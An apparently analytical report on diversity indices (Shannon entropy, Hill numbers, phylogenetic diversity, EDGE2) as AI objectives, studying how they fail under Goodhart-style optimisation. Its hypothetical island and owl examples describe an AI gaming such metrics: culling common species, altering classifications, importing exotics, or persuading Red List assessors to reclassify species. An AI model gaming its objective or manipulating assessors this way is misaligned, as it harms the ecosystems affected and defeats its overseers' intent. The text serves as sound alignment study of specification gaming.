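# Mathematical diversity measures as AI objectives, and how they fail when optimised

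## What diversity indices measure and how targets fail

A diversity index is a formula that measures how varied a collection is with a single number. Ecologists use such indices to compare forests, and economists use them to describe how much a few firms dominate a market. In both cases, a person reads the number and decides what to do. The number can also be an AI system's objective, in which case the system acts to raise it or keep it from falling. A designer who wanted an AI to keep the world diverse would have to choose which index to use and consider what the AI could do while still meeting that objective.

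There is no agreed way to measure diversity, even for living things. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, defines biodiversity as variability within species, between species and of ecosystems, but specifies no way to quantify it. *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices* describes how each field measures what it needs: conservation biologists mostly look at species, ecologists at the composition of communities, and agronomists at genes. These measures can move in different directions. The Living Planet Index, which tracks monitored animal populations around the world, fell by about 28 per cent between 1970 and 2008, while, according to the same paper, the number of species in sampled local plots rose. Some philosophers conclude that science should drop the general concept of biodiversity, and others that it should be narrowed to one measurable dimension. The paper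 does not argue directly that the concept is useful, only that disagreement among measures is not enough to discredit it, since different measures can suit different purposes. That seems right for scientists, who can choose a measure for each job. It helps the designer of an AI less, because an optimiser needs a single number, even if a fixed rule computes that number from several measures.

### Variety, balance and disparity

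Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared uses of the word "diversity" across ecology, economics, energy policy and other fields and found the same three properties under different names. Variety is the number of kinds, which are the categories an index counts, such as species. Balance, which ecologists call evenness, is how equal the kinds are in their number of members, or individuals. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Other things equal, more of any of these means more diversity.

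Stirling holds that each property is necessary and none is sufficient. Twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from the insects, reptiles and mammals, so counting species is not enough without considering how different they are. Disparity alone leaves out balance. An electricity supply that draws 90 per cent of its power from one of three very different sources is arguably less diverse than a supply split evenly between three more similar ones. A pure disparity measure also cannot distinguish a species with a viable population from one with too few members to last. This gap is tolerable when the measure is used for research, but worrying when an AI is instructed to maximise it.

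Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, start from the same three parts but mention definitions that turn balance upside down. If the sizes of populations can themselves be diverse, one large population and one small one are more varied than two equal ones. (Whether diversity is good in itself, their main subject, is a separate matter.)

Disparity also comes first in a sense, because someone has to decide which differences separate two kinds before anyone can count kinds. Some lists treat "renewable energy" as one category, while others split it into half a dozen. An AI with any influence over the classification could therefore raise the number of kinds without changing the things being classified.

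The familiar indices draw on different parts of the three. In Stirling's classification, the Shannon and Simpson indices combine variety with balance and ignore disparity, while Weitzman's function and that of Solow and Polasky express disparity and ignore balance. He doubts that any one index could combine all three in a uniquely robust way. His own formula leaves the weights open:

Δ = Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α · (pᵢ pⱼ)^β

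Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the collection that belong to kinds i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between those kinds, and the sum runs over all pairs of different kinds. With both exponents at 0, every pair adds 1 and the total depends only on variety. With α = 0 and β = 1, the total depends on the shares but not the distances. With α = 1 and β = 0, it depends on the distances but not the shares, and with both at 1 it depends on both. Somebody has to choose α and β, because no fact about birds or power stations determines them, and different choices can give quite different collections the highest total.

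### The island

In an example with invented numbers and dates, an island has 1,000 birds: 700 grey finches, 200 brown finches, 90 owls and 10 kiwis. The two finch lineages split 10 million years ago. The owl lineage split from theirs 60 million years ago, and the kiwi lineage split from all the others 100 million years ago.

Someone who cares only about variety counts four kinds of bird and values them equally, so losing the 10 kiwis would be as bad as losing the 700 grey finches. Someone who cares about balance sees that seven in ten birds belong to one kind, and could improve the balance by adding kiwis or removing grey finches. Someone who cares about disparity considers the brown finch nearly a duplicate of the grey one and would give priority to protecting the kiwi.

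The three people could agree on everything else about the island and still give an AI different objectives. None of the three properties depends on whether the birds are healthy, whether they live in the forest or in cages, or whether 1,000 is a good number of birds.

### Goodhart's law

Such omissions do limited harm while people only read the index. They matter more once someone optimises it, because the index is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control. The more familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In this report, a Goodhart failure means that a proxy stops tracking what it stood for when someone optimises it.

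*Goodhart's Curse*, an article from Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, explains how a powerful optimiser can make a target fail without any malice. Some states of the world have a higher proxy value than their true value warrants. A search for very high proxy values tends to find those states, and a wider search finds smaller flaws in the proxy's definition.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens.

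Regressional failure occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus random error, because selecting the highest proxy values also selects for error. If a conservation agency surveys a hundred islands and protects the one with the highest species count, misidentified birds have probably inflated that count. Manheim and Garrabrant think this problem affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, rates it the easiest variant to address, since Bayesian reasoning can discount a suspiciously good reading.

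Extremal failure occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the link between proxy and goal was observed. Across ordinary forests, species populations of more equal size might well go with better health, but an island with exactly as many kiwis as finches is outside the range of those observations. The model may have been too simple all along but fitted well enough in the middle of the range, or the world may really work differently past some threshold. *Embedded Agency* points out that the change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than noise.

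Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A pond with many species of fish is usually clean, but stocking a dirty pond with new species from a pet shop raises the species count without cleaning the water. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "metric manipulation" for cases where the intervention sets the measure directly, and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades.

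Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. If a scheme pays landowners for each bird species on their land, some will release cage birds just before the count. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is from colonial India, where the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

The cobra story fits an AI whose objective is a diversity index fairly well. The authorities gave people a reason to care about the metric, and the AI's designer does so more thoroughly, because the metric may be the AI's only reason to do anything.

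These failures are not inevitable. Arbital's article acknowledges that nobody has yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for them, and it includes a counterexample from Garrabrant. If proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends heavily on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how likely very large gaps are. Over-optimising is useless for the goal under their weak version of the law and harmful under their strong version, and long tails favour harm. For a diversity index, then, much depends on how far the index and the value of the birds can diverge in unusual states. Surveys of existing forests are poor evidence on that,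 because an AI could bring about states that no forest has ever been in.

### What happens to whatever the target omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formally models an objective that omits some of what a person values. The model describes the world by L attributes, and the person's true utility U rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The AI's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L.

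Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on some state, every attribute outside the objective is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were slightly above its minimum. The AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher on that objective, so the process would not yet have settled.

In their illustration, a platform's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the four squared values at or below 100. The best feasible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, which starts with plenty of diversity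 and well-being, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective includes.

If the AI is given a diversity index as its only objective instead, the objective includes diversity but leaves out everything else about the collection. Stirling models the value of a whole system as the value of its elements plus the value of the portfolio, with diversity in the portfolio term, and warns that diversity rarely comes without trade-offs. An AI that optimises only the index ignores the value of the elements.

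Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level must be compact. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

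In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition, too weak in one way and too strong in another. A toy example that satisfies compactness shows why it is too weak. Let true utility be happiness plus beauty, x + y, with the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither quantity below zero. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a clear loss from a start at 3 and 3, where utility was 6, but a small gain from a start at 2 and 2, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth shows the same kind of failure with such a function.

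He offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy never reaches the best state. The more demanding Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If that holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

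Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it supports, since the harm follows in one step from it and the first theorem. But it replaces a condition on the geometry of utility functions with a question that people can answer case by case. On the island, the omitted feature might be the birds' health, which is now well above its minimum. The question is then whether every island where the birds' health is at its minimum is worse than the present one, however evenly the birds divide among the four kinds. Most people would probably say yes, and for them the argument works. It would not work if the index omitted only the colour of the nests. Neth also stresses that these are long-run results, which do not show how soon the decline begins.

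The argument from freed resources assumes that the objective can always rise a little further, but many diversity indices have a maximum when the list of kinds is fixed. Balance, for instance, is complete once all the kinds are equally numerous. An AI that has reached the maximum gains nothing by diverting more resources from the birds' health, so the index neither forces their health to its minimum nor protects it. All the states at the maximum have the same index value, and which of them the AI brings about depends on whatever else it takes into account, even if that is only cost.

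### Keeping the number up, or driving it up

A designer could instruct an AI to raise a diversity index as far as possible, which sends it towards the maximiser, the state of the collection at which the index is highest. A milder instruction is to keep the index from falling below its current value. An AI that meets this floor has no reason to go further, so the instruction is one simple way to limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists work on limits of that general sort among the responses to badly specified objectives.

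The floor removes the pull towards extreme states, but it still permits many changes. An objective licenses a change if the change does not lower the index, and rewards it if the index rises. Suppose the index depends only on the shares of the four kinds, and the AI halves every population, to 350 grey finches, 100 brown finches, 45 owls and 5 kiwis. The shares stay the same, so the objective licenses the halving but does not reward it. But if the AI also has orders to save money on the island's upkeep, half as many birds may cost less to look after, and the diversity floor will not prevent the halving.

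A floor under a diversity index constrains the one thing that the objective mentions and leaves everything else free to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the opposite safeguard, in which the AI holds every attribute omitted from the objective constant. They show that if the objective also matches the person's values on the remaining attributes, any gain in the objective is a real gain. Baum and Owe imagine a box that maximises the diversity of whatever anyone puts into it and changes nothing else about the contents. The box is a fair way to test intuitions about diversity, but as a model of an AI it assumes that everything else can be held constant, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

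An AI told not to let the index fall, rather than just not to lower it, must also reverse falls it did not cause. If a storm kills half the kiwis, the AI could restore the index by breeding kiwis or, if the index responds to balance, by removing finches. Until the index recovers, the floor works as an order to raise it and rewards the same actions.

People could watch the island and step in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly changing the objective can produce steady improvement if the AI wastes nothing and acts slowly compared with human reactions. But whoever chooses each new objective has to know which attributes matter most at that moment, and Neth objects that people who could measure this would hardly need a proxy. His more modest version only requires someone to recognise whether things are getting better or worse and to stop the optimiser when they get worse, though with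 10 kiwis on the island they would have to notice quickly.

### Four questions for any index

The damage depends on the details of the formula, so each index must be examined separately, using the same four questions.

- What does it take as input? Head counts, shares, a family tree and a table of similarities are all open to error and to tampering, in different ways. An index that needs only one living member of each kind is open to different tricks from one that needs a census.
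- What does it ignore? Whatever does not enter the formula can change without limit while the index stays still, so this settles most of what a floor licenses.
- Where does its maximum lie? The answer may be an island with equal numbers of every kind, or one from which some kind has disappeared altogether, and an AI under orders to raise the index will head there.
- What is the cheapest route to a higher value? Two routes to the same number can differ enormously for the birds. Breeding 690 more kiwis to match the grey finches takes decades and a great deal of forest. Shooting 690 grey finches takes a few weeks.

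## Entropy and Hill numbers: the index that rewards equal populations

The diversity indices ecologists use most take as input only each kind's share of the collection. On the island, the shares are 0.70 for the grey finches, 0.20 for the brown finches, 0.09 for the owls and 0.01 for the kiwis.

Shannon entropy, which *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices* describes as the most common index, came to ecology from communications engineering. It measures how uncertain a person would be about the kind of a bird picked at random:

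H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is again the share of kind i, and ln is the natural logarithm. If nearly every bird were a grey finch, a guess would nearly always be right and H would be close to 0. For the island, H is 0.83. With base-2 logarithms, H is 1.20, which is the average number of yes-or-no questions per bird that an efficient questioner would need to identify the kinds in a long run of birds.

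The Simpson index is the probability that two birds picked at random, with the first put back before the second pick, belong to the same kind. The formula is Σ pᵢ², and the island's value is 0.538. Since a high value means low diversity, ecologists usually either subtract the index from 1, which gives the Gini–Simpson index (0.462), or divide 1 by it, which gives the inverse Simpson index (1.86).

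By 1971 ecologists had so many formulas of this sort that Hurlbert complained, in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, that the term "species diversity" no longer meant anything more than something to do with community structure.

### From entropies to effective numbers

Two years later Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, brought some order to this. He showed that the number of species, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index belong to one continuum of measures, which differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer species. Ecologists now call the members of that continuum Hill numbers:

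D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum runs over the kinds that are present. The higher the order q, the less weight rare kinds get. At q = 0 every kind present adds 1 whatever its share, so D₀ is the number of species, or richness. At q = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as q approaches 1 its value approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy. At q = 2 the formula gives the inverse Simpson index. As q grows without limit, only the most common kind matters, and the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

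In *Entropy and diversity*, Tom Leinster (2020) interprets each Hill number as the average rarity of the birds, where the rarity of a kind is 1/pᵢ. A grey finch on the island has a rarity of 1.43, and a kiwi has a rarity of 100. The parameter q determines which average is used. The arithmetic mean gives richness, the geometric mean gives the exponential of Shannon entropy, and the harmonic mean gives the inverse Simpson index.

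Every Hill number is an effective number, meaning the number of equally common kinds that would give the same value. The island's D₁ is 2.30, so at order 1 it is slightly more diverse than an island with two equally common kinds of bird.

The ecologist Lou Jost argued in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that biologists should always convert their entropies in this way. He compared entropy to the radius of a sphere, which is an index of the sphere's volume but would give an engineer dangerous answers if used in place of the volume. A community of sixteen equally common species should be twice as diverse as a community of eight, but their base-2 entropies are 4 and 3.

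Leinster adapts two of Jost's examples to show how Shannon entropy can misrepresent a loss of diversity. In the first, a plague wipes out 90 per cent of a continent's million equally common species, and entropy falls by about 17 per cent. In the second, a community of four equally common species loses one, and entropy falls by about 21 per cent. An AI told never to let entropy fall by more than a fifth could therefore permit the plague but would have to prevent the loss of the single species. The effective number of species falls by 90 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

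The other example is a lawsuit over an oil company's planned work, which will destroy the wildlife on half of a group of 16 islands. The islands are equal in size and share no species, and each has an effective number of species of 4. The company's lawyers can claim that the work preserves 83 per cent of the group's Shannon entropy, while the environmentalists' lawyers can claim from the same figures that the condemned islands hold 83 per cent of it. The group's effective number of species falls by half, from 64 to 32, as one would expect.

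Jost called the converted figure the "true" diversity, and Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008), in *Is there a "true" diversity?*, objected that the figure is not what the name suggests. The conversion corrects percentages and comparisons between places, but it never changes which of two collections ranks higher, because the exponential of a larger entropy is always larger. An AI that maximises Shannon entropy will therefore choose the same island as one that maximises its exponential.

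### The cull

Leinster proves that, for every order above 0, the Hill number for a fixed list of n kinds is at most n, and reaches n only when all the kinds are equally common. The island has 10 kiwis. If the AI shoots 690 grey finches, 190 brown finches and 80 owls, the island will have 10 of each kind and the highest possible Hill number.

| Measure | Order q | Island now | All 10 kiwis dead | Every kind cut to 10 |
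|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Exponential of Shannon entropy | 1 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| Inverse Simpson | 2 | 1.86 | 1.82 | 4.00 |
| 1 / largest share | ∞ | 1.43 | 1.41 | 4.00 |

The cull kills 960 of the 1,000 birds and leaves every measure in the table at its maximum. Richness was already at its maximum, so the cull would not change the score of an AI told to maximise richness. An AI told to maximise any of the other three measures would score much higher after the cull.

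The deaths themselves don't affect the score, just as halving every population didn't, because the formula uses only the shares. Forty birds in four equal groups have shares of 0.25 each, and so do 4 birds or 4 million. The AI could also reach 4.00 by breeding 1,800 more birds until there were 700 of each kind, and every Hill number would be the same for that island as for the one with 40 survivors. Leinster acknowledges this property and compares diversity to temperature, which doesn't depend on how much of a substance there is.

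His own figures for the great apes provide a worse example of the cull. There are eight species, and about 7.47 billion of the individuals, or 99.99 per cent, are human. The rarest species, the Tapanuli orangutan, has about 800. At almost any order above 0, the effective number of great ape species is barely more than 1. An AI could raise it to 8 by breeding each of the other seven species up to several billion, for which there is no room, or by reducing every species, including humans, to 800.

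Even an AI that stops short of the maximum may start killing. Differentiating the formula shows that, for any finite order above 0, removing a few members of a kind raises D_q if that kind's share is greater than 1/D_q and lowers it if the share is smaller. On the island at order 1, the threshold is 1/2.30, or about 0.43, and only grey finches, at 0.70, are above it. The AI would therefore kill grey finches first and avoid losing brown finches, at least until enough grey finches had died to lower the threshold.

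The softer instruction, to keep the index from falling, still allows an extinction if the AI also kills some of the most common birds. The death of all the kiwis lowers the inverse Simpson index by about 2 per cent, and the AI can restore it to its old level by shooting 34 grey finches. At order 1, it would have to shoot 103. An instruction to keep richness from falling rules out the extinction, because losing the kiwis reduces richness from 4 to 3 and killing finches cannot raise it again. But the AI could still satisfy that instruction with only one kiwi left alive.

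No other formula that uses only the shares would fix the basic defect, because the total cannbe recovered from the shares. Any alternative would also have to give up at least one of certain natural properties, since Leinster proves that the Hill numbers are the only measures that have them all.

Tests on artificial data agree with the algebra. *Dynamic perspectives on biodiversity quantification*, a 2024 paper, applied the Shannon and Simpson indices to invented populations at two dates. When all the species declined, Shannon changed by about 0.004 and Simpson by about 0.03. When a single abundant species declined, Shannon changed by about 0.37 and Simpson by about 0.28.

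### Diversity within places and between them

So far we have treated the island as one place. Ecologists who study several places distinguish three quantities. Alpha diversity is the effective number of kinds in a typical place, gamma diversity is the effective number of kinds when all the places are pooled, and beta diversity is the effective number of distinct places. Jost shows that at order 1, alpha × beta = gamma. Beta is 1 when all the places are identical, and it equals the number of places when the places share no kinds and have equal weight.

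Suppose two islands each have 50 finches and 50 owls. Each island has two equally common kinds, so alpha is 2. The pooled collection also has two, so gamma is 2 and beta is 1. If all the finches are then moved to one island and all the owls to the other, each island has one kind, so alpha falls to 1. Gamma is still 2, since the same 200 birds are alive, and beta rises to 2.

An AI with beta as its target would carry out that separation, and one with alpha as its target would reverse it, so that finches and owls share an island. An AI with gamma as its target would have no reason to do either. Neither change requires any bird to be born or die.

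Alpha can also rise while a kind disappears. Suppose one island has 50 finches and 50 owls and the other has 100 kiwis. Alpha is 1.41 and gamma is 2.83. The AI replaces the kiwis with another 50 finches and 50 owls. Alpha rises to 2, so the typical island has become more diverse, but gamma falls to 2 because no kiwis are left. Conservation scientists worry about a milder version of this, in which widespread generalist species replace local specialists and places come to resemble one another.

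Raw entropies are especially misleading in comparisons of this kind. Jost used counts of 11,696 butterflies from the canopy and the understorey of a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer as in the other. A popular similarity measure divides the alpha index by the gamma index. The result is 0.95 with the raw Gini–Simpson index, which suggests that the layers are nearly identical, but 0.59 with effective numbers, where 0.50 would mean that they had no species in common. An AI deciding whether the forest could lose its canopy would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

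### Shooting barred owls to save spotted owls

People sometimes kill members of a common species to protect a rare one. The largest current plan of this kind in the United States would kill barred owls to protect northern spotted owls. The northern spotted owl lives in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, and the US government has listed it as threatened since 1990. The barred owl is native to eastern North America and spread to the west coast during the twentieth century. It is bigger and more aggressive than the spotted owl, eats a wider range of prey, and drives spotted owls out of their territories.

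In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a strategy under which trained shooters could kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. The Service argues that the loss of old forest and competition from barred owls are pushing the spotted owl towards extinction, and that protecting forest alone will not be enough. It estimates that the shooters would kill less than half of one per cent of North America's barred owls each year. Wiens and colleagues (2021) tested removal experimentally in *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator*, and found that spotted owl populations declined by about 0.2 per cent a year where crews removed barred owls and by about 12 per cent a year where they did not.

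Animal-protection groups, led by Animal Wellness Action and the Center for a Humane Economy, object to the scale of the killing. They also argue that it will not work for long, because barred owls from neighbouring forest will move into the empty territories and the shooting will never be able to stop. They expect shooters to kill some spotted owls by mistake, and they regard the barred owl's spread as a normal range expansion, like those species have always made. These two groups and another, Friends of Animals, challenged the strategy in federal court. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a resolution to overturn it, but the Senate rejected the resolution by 72 votes to 25 in October 2025, which left the strategy in force and did not affect the lawsuits.

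The Service acted under the Endangered Species Act, which protects particular listed species, and weighed forecasts about one bird species against the deaths of another. It did not use a diversity index to choose this programme, but we can still ask which indices would have gone up.

Much depends on which birds are counted. If a forest has 90 barred owls and 10 spotted owls, and only owls are counted, richness is 2, D₁ is 1.38 and D₂ is 1.22. Shooting 80 barred owls raises D₁ and D₂ to 2 and leaves richness unchanged. A richness target gives the AI a reason to shoot only if it expects the spotted owls to disappear otherwise, which is roughly the Service's own reason. D₁ and D₂ reward the shooting immediately, whatever the AI expects to happen to the spotted owls. Once only 10 barred owls remain, shooting more lowers both indices, because barred owls become the rarer species. If managers wanted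 to remove every barred owl, an AI that maximised D₁ or D₂ would help them remove the first 80 but oppose removing the last 10.

The answer changes if the list covers every bird in the forest. Suppose D₁ for the whole bird community is 20. By the rule above, culling a species raises the index only if that species makes up more than a twentieth of all the birds, and owls make up far less than that. Each barred owl killed therefore lowers the index very slightly, and the programme raises it only if enough spotted owls return to offset the loss. Shooting the most common songbird, however, would raise the index.

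Suppose instead that a region has 1,000 barred owls and 500 spotted owls, both secure and likely to remain so. The Service would have no case for killing any, and an AI with a richness target would have no reason to either. But if the index counts only owls, D₁ is 1.89 and D₂ is 1.80, and both rise to 2 if the AI shoots 500 barred owls. This seems to me the more telling of the two tests, because the index still rewards a cull without the threat of extinction that persuades people to accept the real one.

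### The ecologists' reply

An ecologist could fairly object that all of this misuses the indices, which exist to describe communities. Somebody who reads that a forest has an effective number of 12 will also know how many trees are standing. The ecologist E. C. Pielou, whom Leinster quotes, dismissed as superstition the idea that a diversity index could be a "talisman" for understanding a community. Leinster advises plotting the Hill numbers for all orders at once, so that nobody can pick the one that suits their case. This is a good safeguard against a biased reader but does little against an optimiser, because the whole curve is flat at its highest possible level when populations are equal.

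Conservation scientists also point out that a diversity index doesn't account for a project's goals. In *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, Fletcher, Green and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 years of bird counts from an abandoned farm in north-east England left to turn back into woodland. Woodland birds increased in both species and numbers, which was the aim. Total richness fell because the farmland species left, and the Shannon-based Hill number fell too. The Simpson-based one rose slightly because it gives more weight to common species. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that total richness alone would have been misleading about whether the project had met its goals.

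I think the reply successfully defends ecology. It is less reassuring about AI, because a designer looking for a diversity objective would naturally choose the formulas that ecologists have tested most. Governments have also already turned biodiversity indicators into targets. *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (Newton, 2011) applies Goodhart's warning to one of them, the Red List Index, which measures species' extinction risk.

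The indicators that governments follow do at least respond to population size. Buckland and colleagues, in *Monitoring change in biodiversity through composite indices* (2005), saw merit in a modified Shannon index and in the geometric mean of relative abundance, which compares each species' count with an earlier count of the same species. Buckland (2011) notes that the Living Planet Index and the UK's Wild Bird Indicators both use the geometric mean. For the island, this is the fourth root of the product of four ratios, each being one kind's present count divided by its original count. It starts at 1 and falls to 0.09 after the cull to 10 birds of each kind, so an AI with this objective would have a strong reason not to cull them.

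But the AI would have other options, because doubling one population exactly cancels out halving another, whatever their sizes. If it breeds 10 more kiwis, it can shoot 350 grey finches and the index will still be 1.

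## Faith's phylogenetic diversity: keeping every branch with one specimen

The entropy-based indices treat the brown finch and the kiwi simply as two kinds, although the brown finch has a close relative on the island and the kiwi has none. In *Conservation evaluation and phylogenetic diversity* (1992), the biologist Daniel Faith proposed an index that takes relatedness into account. He started from the problem of which species to protect when resources are limited. He wanted the protected set to have as much feature diversity as possible, meaning the variety of characteristics across its species. Feature diversity is hard to measure directly, so he proposed predicting it from the evolutionary tree.

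His index, phylogenetic diversity or PD, is the total length of the branches that the protected species keep:

PD = Σ L_b

Here L_b is the length of branch b, usually in millions of years, and the sum runs over every branch that leads to at least one species in the set. The rationale is that species inherit features from their ancestors and gain new ones along each branch. Two species that split recently probably share most of their features, so protecting the second adds few new ones. A species alone on a long branch has probably gained many features that no other species has, including some that nobody has discovered or found a use for. Conservationists call the benefit of keeping such features available "option value".

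The island's tree has six branches.

| Branch | Length (million years) | Birds that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Grey finch only | 10 | Grey finches |
| Brown finch only | 10 | Brown finches |
| Ancestors of both finches | 50 | Either finch |
| Owl only | 60 | Owls |
| Ancestors of finches and owls | 40 | Any finch or owl |
| Kiwi only | 100 | Kiwis |
| Total | 270 | |

Losing all 700 grey finches reduces phylogenetic diversity by 10 million years, because the brown finches keep the branch the two share. Losing the 10 kiwis reduces it by 100 million years. Losing both kinds of finch, 900 birds in all, reduces it by only 70 million years, so an AI maximising this measure that could save either the finches or the kiwis would save the kiwis.

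How much PD is lost with the kiwis depends on whether the index counts branches back to the root of the whole tree. The finches and owls last shared an ancestor 60 million years ago, so an index that counted only the branches between them would also drop the 40 million years before that ancestor, for a total loss of 140 million. Faith (2007) rejects that reading in *The Role of the Phylogenetic Diversity Measure, PD, in Bio-informatics* and insists that his definition always included the root. In his original example, a set of bumblebee species has a PD of 50 with the root and 49 without it. It makes sense to keep counting the older branch, because the features that arose on it still exist in the finches and owls.

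Counting from the root also assumes that other life survives outside the set. If every other living thing had died, the last kiwi on Earth would still have a PD of 100 on the island's tree. Faith acknowledges that a planet with only one species left would have little feature diversity, but sets this case aside as unrealistic. It is unrealistic for a conservation agency, but a powerful AI might be able to bring about such a state.

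### One bird of each kind

The formula doesn't include the number of birds. The island's PD is 270 with 1,000 birds, and it would still be 270 with only one grey finch, one brown finch, one owl and one kiwi.

This makes PD safer than the Hill numbers in one respect. Shooting grey finches until they are as few as the kiwis raises most Hill numbers but leaves PD unchanged, so an AI that maximises PD has no reason to shoot them. But an instruction to keep PD from falling still allows 996 of the 1,000 birds to die, as does an instruction to keep richness from falling. PD differs from richness only in how much it falls when the last member of a kind dies, which is 100 for a kiwi and 10 for a grey finch.

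One bird of each kind cannot breed, so PD would fall as the four birds died. An AI ordered to keep PD at 270 for a century would need breeding populations or some other way to replace the birds. Even an order that long would require only as many birds as it takes to avoid extinction.

PD reaches its maximum once every species on a fixed list is present. If the list is open, the AI can raise PD further by bringing in new species. A single bird whose lineage split from the kiwi's 80 million years ago would add 80, which is more than both finches contribute. Nobles (2025), in *The ethical foundations of biodiversity metrics*, points out that if people really valued species richness, they should not object to raising it with exotic species or genetic modification, yet many environmentalists would. The point about exotic species applies equally to PD.

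If branch lengths represent genetic change, a laboratory could lengthen a new species' branch by making more genetic modifications. This is less of a problem if they represent time, because a species created today starts with a branch of almost no length. But dates are estimates, and an AI that could choose among plausible trees could choose the one with the longest branches.

### Adding the risk of extinction

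PD treats a species with 10 members the same as one with 10 million, although the species with 10 is much more likely to go extinct. In 2007 the Zoological Society of London introduced EDGE (Evolutionarily Distinct and Globally Endangered), a score that combines ancestry with extinction risk. The Society uses it to choose species for conservation projects.

The evolutionary part, ED, divides the length of each branch equally among the living species that descend from it. Each finch gets its own 10 million years, half of the 50 that the two finches have in common, and a third of the 40 that they have in common with the owl, for a total of 48.3. The owl gets 73.3 and the kiwi 100, and the four values add up to 270. The full score is:

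EDGE = ln(1 + ED) + GE × ln 2

GE is the species' extinction risk category on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). It runs from 0 for Least Concern to 4 for Critically Endangered, and each step up raises the score as much as doubling 1 + ED. If the kiwi is Critically Endangered and the grey finch is of Least Concern, the kiwi scores 7.39 and the finch 3.90.

The weakness of ED is that it divides a branch in the same way whether the other species on it are safe or nearly extinct. Gumbs, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *The EDGE2 protocol*, replaced the score with one that allows for this:

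EDGE2 = ED2 × p

Here p is the species' estimated probability of extinction, based on a 50-year horizon. It is 0.97 for a Critically Endangered species and halves with each safer category, down to about 0.06 for Least Concern. ED2 is the length of the species' own branch plus a part of each ancestral branch, which is that branch's length multiplied by the probability that every other species descended from it will die out. The resulting score is the expected loss of PD that would be averted by making the species secure.

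Suppose the kiwi is Critically Endangered, the owl is Vulnerable (p = 0.24) and both finches are Least Concern. The EDGE2 scores are 97 for the kiwi, 14.6 for the owl and 0.8 for each finch. If the brown finch then becomes Critically Endangered, the grey finch's ED2 rises from 13.6 to 67.9, because the grey finch may soon be the only species that preserves the finches' ancestral branch. Gumbs and colleagues found this effect in a real species, the Indian pangolin, whose distinctiveness rises under the new method because the other three species in its genus are all Critically Endangered.

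When applied to 6,253 mammal species, the method ranked the mountain pygmy possum first, with an expected loss of 25 million years of evolutionary history. Securing the 100 highest-ranking threatened species, or 1.6 per cent of all mammal species, would avert 23 per cent of the expected loss across mammals.

Population size matters again once extinction risk is included, because the Red List's assessors consider how abundant a species is. An AI that minimised the expected loss of PD would usually keep more than 10 kiwis. But every species in a category gets its extinction probability from the same range, so extra birds make no difference unless they move the species into a safer category. A species of Least Concern has no safer category to reach. The AI could also lower the expected loss by persuading assessors to move a species into a safer category when it was no safer than before.

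### Phylogenetic indicators in the Kunming-Montreal framework

Governments already track some of these quantities. In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of goals and targets for protecting nature. Under its monitoring system, every country is asked to report on headline indicators, while reporting on component and complementary indicators is optional.

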